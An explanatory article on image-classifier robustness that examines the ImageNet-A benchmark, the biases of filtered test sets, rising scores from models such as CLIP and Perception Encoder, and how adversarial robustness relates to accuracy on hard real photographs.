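A low score on a filtered test may say as much about the filter as about the model. Suppose that two models are each 80% accurate on 1,000 images, so each gets 200 wrong. A new test keeps only the 200 images that the first model gets wrong. The first model scores 0% by construction, and the second model's score depends on how many errors the two have in common:

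| Images both models get wrong | Second model's score on the filtered test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 40 (independent errors) | 80% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 200 (identical errors) | 0% |

In general:

second model's score = 1 − (images both get wrong) / (images the first gets wrong)

The two models are equally accurate, but a test filtered to keep the first model's errors makes the second look better unless their errors are identical. The ranking would reverse if the test kept the second model's errors instead. The same caution applies to the launch scores on Humanity's Last Exam, because the organisers had already removed questions that the filtering models could answer.

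DenseNet-121 scored 2.16% on ImageNet-A, although it played no part in building the dataset. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. If DenseNet's errors were independent of those of the networks used to filter ImageNet-A's images, it should have scored about 90% there too. Its much lower score shows that DenseNet and the filtering networks share most of these failures.

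Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it scored 2.17%, so switching to a different design helped no more than retraining the same one. The strict filter probably helped keep this score low. Retraining tends to change a network's answers on borderline photographs, and the filter had removed many of those by rejecting any photograph with even one correctly classified crop or more than 15% confidence in the correct class.

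DenseNet's score of 2% applies only to the photographs that the filter kept, and its accuracy on unfiltered photographs from the web can be much higher. The filter discarded 89% of the dragonfly photographs. If DenseNet classifies 95% of the discarded photographs and 2% of the rest correctly, its accuracy on all the dragonfly photographs is about 85%.

Hard examples don't always transfer this well. Hendrycks and colleagues point to a text dataset where GPT-1, though weaker than BERT, did not reliably fail on the examples BERT got wrong. They note that text datasets are usually filtered to remove only the easiest examples, whereas they kept only the hardest. They also cite evidence that most norm-bounded adversarial examples transfer only between models of the same family. But the images in ImageNet-A were hard for every kind of network they tested, including vision transformers, which work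 quite differently from ResNet-50.

### Backgrounds, small objects and wrong labels

Li and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty of ImageNet-A comes from how the photographs are composed. The objects are often small, and the backgrounds are often cluttered or unusual, such as a stingray lying on a shore. Ten volunteers cropped the images by hand to leave only the labelled object. Li and colleagues then compared several networks on the full and cropped images:

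| Network | Full image | Cropped image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |

Cropping removes the background, but it also makes the object larger once the network resizes the image. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on cropped images with the object at roughly its original size. Accuracy was 16.9%, so removing the background accounts for about two thirds of the gain and enlarging the object for the rest.

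The selection effect makes ResNet-50's gain look slightly larger than it is. The network started at 0% by construction, so almost any change to the images could only raise its score. But the retrained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on the full images, which suggests the selection effect accounts for only a few points of the gain. Cropping also helped networks that had no role in the filtering.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the dataset is for. A classifier that works alone has to handle small objects and odd backgrounds, and Li and colleagues agree that an ideal classifier would. But they argue that in practice classifiers are often parts of larger systems that locate the object first. A better test for those systems would isolate the object. Composition also can't fully explain the errors, because ResNet-50 still misclassified three quarters of the cropped images.

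The volunteers removed 127 of the 7,500 images (1.7%) as bad test items, because they showed objects from several categories or because nobody could recognise the object even with the label. One image labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and another labelled "cucumber" showed a pair of eyeshades instead.

Li and colleagues also built a stricter dataset, ImageNet-A-Plus, in which the object fills about as much of the image as in ordinary ImageNet photographs. They removed the images that ResNet-50 recognised after cropping, which left 3,286. Two people who had passed a qualifying test classified 600 of these and scored 79.5% and 76.7%. The best network in the study scored 49.6% on the full set.

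The two people's errors partly overlapped. The first person missed 123 images, and the second got 76 of those right, so the second person would have scored 62% on a test made only of the first person's errors. This is lower than the second person's 76.7% on all the images, so some images were hard for both. But their errors overlapped far less than those of DenseNet and the ResNet-50 filter. Images that people found harder were also harder for the networks.

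### Fairness of filtered tests

Phang and colleagues examined whether filtered tests rank models fairly. They applied AFLite, a filtering method for text, to four English datasets, with 18 different models as the filter. AFLite uses the filtering model to convert each example into a list of numbers. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, removes the examples that most of them predict correctly, and repeats.

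Stronger filters generally produced harder tests for all the models. On one natural language inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, while guessing would score about 33%. This narrow range makes it hard to tell models apart. On a 1,000-question test, a score near 40% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could easily reorder models with similar scores.

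The ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. Scores fell most for models built from the same pretrained network as the filter, which is another example of the selection effect. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in Adversarial NLI, but there were too few datasets of this kind to draw a firm conclusion.

AFLite also kept an unusually large share of examples on which human annotators disagreed. Some of these have no single correct answer, so a model may lose points for choosing a reasonable one. Phang and colleagues ask researchers to take these biases into account when comparing models, but don't conclude that researchers should abandon filtered tests.

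These objections seem weaker for ImageNet-A now than when it appeared. Its filter, ResNet-50, is an old design, so the dataset no longer puts one leading model at an obvious disadvantage to another. The graduate students also rejected unclear photographs, which AFLite cannot do. The bias matters more for a new test whose filters are still among the models that people want to compare.

### From 2% to over 90%

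Scores on ImageNet-A have risen from about 2% to slightly above the human estimate. The table combines results from Hendrycks and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Meta's model of the same name.

| Model | Training images | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, with a larger ImageNet | About 14 million | 11.4% |
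| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 28.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet | 38.1% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet and extra images | 83.7% |
| CoCa | 4.8 billion | 90.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder | 5.4 billion | 92.6% |

CoCa reached the human estimate in 2022, and Perception Encoder passed it in April 2025. The last three results are zero-shot, meaning the models were not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. They learned from images paired with text, and they classify a photograph by picking the class whose short description matches it best.

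*IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) compared several mid-size vision models. The best on ImageNet-A was a smaller version of Perception Encoder, with 90.24%. Bolya and colleagues had reported 89.0% for their model of that size, so differences of about a point between papers may come from the test procedure. The comparison left out larger models, so it doesn't show whether any of them has passed 92.6%.

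More training data explains only part of the rise. Hendrycks and colleagues gained about nine points by first training a ResNet-50 on the larger version of ImageNet, which has roughly ten times as many images. Replacing parts of ResNet-50 with a newer design called Res2Net gained more, raising its score from 2.2% to 14.6% without extra data. Common data augmentation methods, which alter or combine training images, added at most about five points. Perception Encoder did better than SigLIP 2 with about half as many training images.

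Larger networks and higher image resolution seem to have contributed a great deal. Perception Encoder comes in three sizes:

| Parameters | Image width in pixels | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 224 | 78.4% | 62.4% | 71.9% |
| 0.3 billion | 336 | 83.5% | 89.0% | 84.7% |
| 1.9 billion | 448 | 85.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% |

From the smallest to the middle size, the error rate fell by 24% on ordinary ImageNet, 46% on ObjectNet and 71% on ImageNet-A. Size and resolution increase together, so their effects can't be separated from the table. Higher resolution is a plausible cause, since the objects in ImageNet-A are often small.

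Bolya and colleagues also measured the effects of individual changes while keeping the data and total training computation fixed. Raising the final resolution from 224 to 336 pixels improved ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and the average over six tests, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, by 1.4. Doubling the batch size improved them by 0.6 and 1.1 points, respectively. They attribute this to hard negatives, since the model must match each image to its own text rather than any other text in the batch, and a larger batch is more likely to contain a wrong text that nearly fits. Training on 22 million captioned videos at the end raised the largest model's ImageNet-A score from 91.2% to 92.6%.

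Scores also rose on ObjectNet, which no model filtered, so the general improvement is real. The best score on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet was 88.2%, and the same model scored 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet classes. The much steeper rise on ImageNet-A may still be partly due to its filter, ResNet-50. As new designs become less like ResNet-50, their errors may overlap less with its errors, which could raise their ImageNet-A scores without any general gain in ability.

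The largest Perception Encoder scores higher on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many similar breeds of dog, while ImageNet-A has 200 that are easy to tell apart. Photographs that were extremely hard for ResNet-50 can therefore be easier for a modern model to classify than two nearly identical breeds.

The comparison with people is uncertain, partly because the 90% figure is an estimate for a few graduate students who had memorised the classes. The two people Li and colleagues tested scored lower, but on a stricter set of images. Wrong labels also affect scores this high. Perception Encoder's 7.4% error rate is about 555 images, and the 127 images that Li's volunteers removed could account for up to 23% of those errors.

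### Test images in the training data

The images in ImageNet-A came from public websites, and modern vision models train on billions of images from the web. Zero-shot models may therefore have seen some of the test images, perhaps with text that names the object. Li and colleagues warned in 2021 that extra training data from the internet could contain test images.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated the problem in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* CLIP is an earlier zero-shot model, and its open version was trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million images with text. They found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, while ImageNet's own training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04% of them. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of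 0.14% of the ordinary ImageNet validation images.

CLIP was more accurate on sketches that resembled images in its training data. It correctly classified about 35% of the sketches with no close match in that data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. The duplicates may not have caused the difference, because common subjects are both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close match.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP performs well because its training data contains close matches to the test images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, removed every LAION image that was even closer, and retrained CLIP on the rest. The pruned dataset was no more similar to the test images than ImageNet was. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches could not explain most of CLIP's performance.

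Those experiments don't measure how many ImageNet-A photographs were in Perception Encoder's training set, which is more than 13 times as large as LAION-400M. If 3.1% of ImageNet-A was in it, the same share as for the sketches, and Perception Encoder would have misclassified all of those images without the exact copies, its score would fall from 92.6% to roughly 89.5%. Copies would have to be much more common to explain a large part of the rise from 2%.

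## Does robustness to perturbations carry over to hard real examples, or the reverse?

On current evidence, robustness to small perturbations brings little robustness to hard real examples, and the reverse also seems to hold. Networks trained to resist small perturbations usually do worse on ImageNet-A than similar networks without that training. At least one network without adversarial training does fairly well on ImageNet-A but misclassifies almost every image when attacked with very small perturbations.

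### Adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on ImageNet-A. Its accuracy was 1.68%, compared with 2.17% for an ordinary ResNet-50, a difference of about 37 photographs out of 7,500. The size of the drop means little because accuracy this close to zero can't fall far, but adversarial training could have raised accuracy substantially and did not.

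Training on hard photographs did no better. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained further on 80% of ImageNet-A still scored below 2% accuracy on the remaining 20%, perhaps because six thousand training images are too few.

CLIP models allow a more informative test because their scores start well above zero. Developers make a "robust CLIP" by fine-tuning a trained CLIP model's image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, on perturbed images. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) compared 22 vision-language models, including six robust CLIPs. The robust CLIPs scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, lower than standard CLIP, although the two were comparable on ordinary ImageNet. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly all the tests.

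### One encoder before and after fine-tuning

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, measured both kinds of robustness on a single network, a small version of CLIP. They attacked it using ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. They then tested two adversarially fine-tuned versions of the same network:

- PMG-AFT trains on perturbed ImageNet photographs with their class labels, and penalises outputs that differ from the original CLIP's.
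- AdvFLYP, their own method, perturbs a million images from the web and trains the encoder to match each one to its caption, as CLIP's original training did. The version below also penalises large changes in the encoder's output.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on unaltered images and then under attack. ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Test set | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | PMG-AFT | PMG-AFT, attacked | AdvFLYP | AdvFLYP, attacked |
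|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75 | 1.14 | 61.74 | 39.42 | 52.43 | 31.15 |
| ImageNet-R | 65.10 | 6.32 | 59.94 | 40.95 | 60.40 | 42.45 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.47 | 5.08 | 36.91 | 25.07 | 37.07 | 25.36 |
| ObjectNet | 33.28 | 0.12 | 21.47 | 9.61 | 22.36 | 10.72 |
| ImageNet-A | 29.71 | 0.09 | 12.32 | 3.01 | 13.32 | 4.04 |

The original CLIP correctly classifies 29.71% of the 7,500 ImageNet-A photographs, or about 2,230. Under attack, it gets about seven right. Its accuracy without an attack is far below the best current scores but more than ten times that of ResNet-50, and this improvement gave almost no protection even at the smallest attack budget.

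Fine-tuning restored much of the accuracy under attack, but accuracy without an attack fell much more on some datasets than on others. PMG-AFT lost 59% of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A and 35% on ObjectNet, compared with 8% on ImageNet-R and 6% on the sketches. It gained slightly on ordinary ImageNet, presumably because it was trained on ImageNet photographs.

The heavy losses may occur because a fine-tuned encoder responds less to fine detail. In tests with random noise on images from 16 datasets, *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning made CLIP encoders much less sensitive to small variations in pixels. Objects in ImageNet-A are often small, so an encoder that responds less to fine detail may miss them but still recognize a drawing by its bold outlines. No experiment here tests this explanation directly.

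Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often images are attacked. On ImageNet-A, AdvFLYP is 3.95 percentage points more accurate than the original CLIP under attack, but 16.39 points less accurate without one. Judged by average accuracy, it is better only when attackers alter more than 81% of the images. The break-even point is 51% for ObjectNet and 20% for ordinary ImageNet.

The ImageNet-A photographs that the network classifies correctly are also easier to attack than those in ImageNet or ObjectNet. AdvFLYP's accuracy under attack is 59% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet, 48% on ObjectNet and 30% on ImageNet-A. The network probably classifies many of the hard photographs correctly by only a small margin, which a small perturbation can remove.

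Xing and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on 14 other datasets at the same budget. AdvFLYP raised average accuracy under attack from CLIP's 0.05% to 37.74%, but lowered average clean accuracy from 62.03% to 55.84%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack dropped quickly at budgets larger than the one used in training, to 20.35% at 2/255 and 3.98% at 4/255.

One rival method, TGA-ZSR, averaged 37.93% accuracy under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. If tested with PGD alone, it would have ranked close to the best.

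### Mixing clean and perturbed images

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on real images. *RobustART* (2021) trained networks on batches with equal numbers of clean images and perturbed copies, much as Goodfellow and colleagues did with handwritten digits. This improved vision transformers' accuracy on clean images but lowered that of convolutional networks such as ResNet. In the same tests, a vision transformer trained only on perturbed images failed to converge.

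*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) uses adversarial perturbations mainly to improve accuracy on clean images and on images from unfamiliar sources. It reports a larger gain in clean accuracy than an earlier multi-step method, with 70% greater efficiency. So training on perturbed images can improve accuracy on real ones, at least for transformers, when the training is designed for that purpose. The fine-tuned CLIP models were designed to resist attacks, so their accuracy losses on ImageNet-A don't show that training on perturbed images is always harmful.

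### Better encoders under attack

Changes in network design and scale greatly raised scores on ImageNet-A, but there is weaker evidence that they also help against small perturbations. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) compared vision transformers with ResNets. Transformers began to outperform ResNets on ImageNet-A when both were pretrained on JFT-300M, a very large image collection. ResNets did better against the FGSM attack, but neither design had an advantage against PGD, a stronger attack.

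*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) tested ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network, on ten ImageNet classes. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 89.4% under FGSM and to 8.4% under PGD. The perturbation budget of 0.1 was more than six times the usual 4/255, so the test doesn't show how the network would do against a typical attack.

Scale helps more against visible changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image encoders with coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, noise, blur and artistic renditions. None of these changes had a norm limit or used the model's gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. They fitted this line to the results:

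average success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

On this line, a model trained on 1.2 million images has an average success rate of about 36%, and one trained on 22 billion has about 23%. A tenfold increase in model size went with a larger fall, of 13.4 percentage points. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures don't separate the effect of size from the effect of data. DINOv2, which learned from a carefully selected set of images, had the lowest rate, 10.3%.

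Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images covered with geometric masks. The networks learned to handle new arrangements of the shapes but not new colours, so robustness carried over only partly, even from one version of the masks to another.

### Why one can exist without the other

A test within the ε-ball checks whether a model's answer is stable around an image it already classifies correctly. It doesn't check whether the model has a good reason for the answer. The tendency of networks to associate snow with shovels suggests a simple example. Suppose two linear classifiers decide whether a photograph contains a shovel. Each feature is a number, and a positive score means "shovel":

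- Background classifier: score = shape + 3 × snow − 2
- Shape classifier: score = shape + 2 × texture − 0.5

The texture feature is zero in all four of these unaltered photographs.

| Photograph | Shape | Snow | Background classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shovel in snow | 1 | 1 | 2 (right) | 0.5 (right) |
| Grass, no shovel | 0 | 0 | −2 (right) | −0.5 (right) |
| Shovel on grass | 1 | 0 | −1 (wrong) | 0.5 (right) |
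| Snow, no shovel | 0 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | −0.5 (right) |

Suppose the test set contains only the first two photographs, which match the usual association, and an attacker can change every feature by 0.3. The attack moves the background classifier's score by at most 1.2, which is too little to change either answer, so its robust accuracy is 100%. The background classifier still gets both of the unusual photographs wrong. The shape classifier gets all four photographs right, but the attack can move its score by 0.9, mostly through the texture feature, which is enough to change every answer.

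As a set, the photographs in ImageNet-A differ greatly from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues compared them using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a standard network's outputs differ between two sets of images. The distance is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between either of these and ImageNet-A. Stability within 1/255 of an ImageNet photograph therefore gives no assurance that a network will correctly classify ImageNet-A photographs, such as one of a stingray on a shore.

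Correcting which parts of an image a model relies on can help with such photographs without any search for adversarial examples. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, had a language model list the visible parts of each class, such as a beak and wings for a bird, and another model mark these parts in the training images. They fine-tuned vision transformers to base their answers on the marked regions and ignore the rest. Fine-tuning on only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes, improved results on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and three other sets. Results also improved for classes left out of the fine-tuning, which supports the view that reliance on backgrounds causes part of the difficulty.

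A controlled experiment shows a similar difference between ordinary and adversarial mistakes. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) designed a visual task with a known true boundary between classes and approximated training on unlimited data. The network's ordinary test errors were mostly near that boundary, where people also find the images difficult. Adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes.

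Kindermans and Staats then restricted the attack to the data manifold, the set of images that the task could produce. This removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and the rest resembled ordinary test errors. Training with random noise had a similar effect. Most adversarial examples in this task were therefore inputs that would never occur naturally, and the few that could were hard in the ordinary sense. Photographs have no known manifold or exact boundary, so the 90% figure may not apply to them.

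### Transfer between model families

The photographs in ImageNet-A fooled every kind of network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, whereas most small perturbations transfer only within one family of models. Changing the training data didn't make the photographs easier. Hendrycks and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 to recognise scenes, hoping it would make different mistakes, and then trained it on ImageNet. Its accuracy on the photographs was 1.56%, slightly below that of the ordinary ResNet-50.

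Some perturbations transfer between model families when the budget is large. Gupta and Passerone perturbed 500 images with ConvNeXt at ε = 0.1 and gave them to ImageBind, an encoder that uses a vision transformer. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained on ImageBind's outputs fell from 100% to 74.8%. A direct attack on ConvNeXt-L at the same budget reduced its accuracy to 8.4%.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the strict filter for ImageNet-A removed borderline cases, whereas a standard attack only has to fool one network once. An attack that required equally consistent failures might find perturbations that transfer better.

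### The argument from errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples are closely connected to more ordinary mistakes. Their argument starts with a linear classifier and an image it gets right. All the errors lie on the far side of a flat boundary, in a region called a half-space. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable with the same standard deviation. If d is the ℓ2 distance to the boundary, the error rate μ is the probability that this variable exceeds d. Therefore:

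d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise typically has a length of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. A 1% error rate in this noise therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is. Changing every value in the image by one brightness level moves it a distance of roughly 0.23.

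The formula also shows why small perturbations are hard to defend against. Doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 would require the error rate in the same noise to fall from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level σ that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Most of these distances were close to the formula's prediction. They also applied a theorem that holds for any boundary shape. If noisy copies of an image are misclassified with probability μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ). A half-space reaches this limit, so no other error region with the same probability has a larger median distance.

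There are several reasons for caution:

- The theorem is about noisy images. A clean image could in principle lie further from any error, and the evidence that it usually doesn't comes from experiments.
- The half-space formula can miss closer errors. For one photograph of a panda, it predicted a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that class found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong answer found "indri" at 0.024.
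- The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was further from its errors than the formula predicts. On MNIST, PGD training increased robustness to small perturbations without reducing errors in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat.

Robustness to noise also doesn't extend to every other kind of image corruption. In CIFAR-10 tests by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training improved average accuracy over a set of common corruptions, with large gains on noise and blur. But under the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

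The argument is even weaker for hard real examples. Noise doesn't change the object, its pose or its background, while ImageNet-A and ObjectNet change all three. Hendrycks and colleagues tried repainting training images in the textures of artworks. This method had greatly improved robustness to artificial corruptions, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points.

### The argument from fragile features

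Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose a different connection, based on what networks learn from real data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to point to the correct label. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each input. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong label.

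Ordinary training favors features that help predict the label, whether or not people can see them. On this account, a network learns faint but predictive patterns, and an adversarial perturbation replaces the patterns of one class with those of another. Separately trained networks are likely to learn similar patterns, which would also explain why some perturbations transfer from one network to another.

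Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with a dataset that looks completely mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the image as a cat. To a person, it still looks like a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

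The new network classified ordinary test images with good accuracy. The visible content of the training images had no useful relation to their labels, so the network must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real images.

In the opposite experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave some robustness. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, much of that robustness was missing. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0% with ordinary training on the rebuilt images, compared with 61.6% with adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features.

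Crawford and colleagues also argue that some adversarial examples use no features of the data. They call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of weights. To distinguish bugs from perturbations that alter features of the data, they train several networks of the same design from different random starting points. If a perturbation changes the other networks' outputs about as much as a real change of class would, it has probably altered features of the data. If the other networks' outputs barely change, it is probably a bug.

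In one test, they applied the ordinary random changes used in training, such as flips, crops, small rotations and shifts in colour, to images that had already been attacked:

| Adversarial images | Still given the attacker's label | Back to the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Made so as not to transfer | 3.9% | 85.7% |

Bugs were common at small perturbation budgets, while larger attacks mostly used features. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well but failed once the budget was large enough to alter features, at about 32/255 on CIFAR-10. Crawford and colleagues expect real cases to fall on a spectrum between the two.

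Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that other kinds of adversarial example exist, and cited one that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed. These examples don't contradict their claim that fragile features are enough to make a network vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful fragile features are. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

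The account suggests why adversarial training lowers accuracy on hard real examples. A network that stops using fragile features loses real evidence about the label. Robust features, such as a large, clear outline, may be enough to classify an ordinary photograph, but the network may also need the fragile ones when the object is small and the background is cluttered. This is consistent with the fine-tuned CLIP models' large drops in accuracy on ImageNet-A, but those experiments didn't measure which features the models stopped using.

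### Which threat is realistic?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that small-norm attacks are seldom the realistic threat. They say that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of an attacker who would face those rules. They accept rough sketches and hypothetical future threats, but want researchers to favour real-world situations.

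The limit on perturbation size is hard to justify by this standard. Someone trying to get a banned image past an automatic filter doesn't usually need the change to be invisible. The image only has to remain recognisable to the people who will look at it, so the attacker can crop it, cover part of it or add a border.

Some realistic attacks need no computation. Jia and colleagues tested models on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a handwritten label naming something else. Robust CLIP was 31.6% accurate on these photographs, lower than standard CLIP. Fine-tuning against invisible perturbations had made the models more vulnerable to this simple attack. Ford and colleagues similarly argue that a model that fails on randomly corrupted images is already insecure, because an attacker can use one of those images.

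The main reply is that a norm limit makes claims about robustness testable. Carlini and colleagues argue that every defence needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, even when the motive for the research isn't security. Without one, either no experiment could prove the defence wrong or almost any experiment would. For example, a single counterexample refutes the claim that no change of up to 8/255 alters a model's answer on a given image. If the claim is true and the network is small enough, a verifier can prove it.

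A high score on ImageNet-A doesn't support a comparable claim, because it is an average over 7,500 photographs that someone happened to find and puts no limit on how badly the model might do on the next unusual scene. Researchers can't search all possible scenes for the worst one, because nobody has defined the set. But each failure on ImageNet-A is a mistake on a real photograph, while a failure within the ε-ball may involve an image that no camera would produce and no attacker would bother to make.
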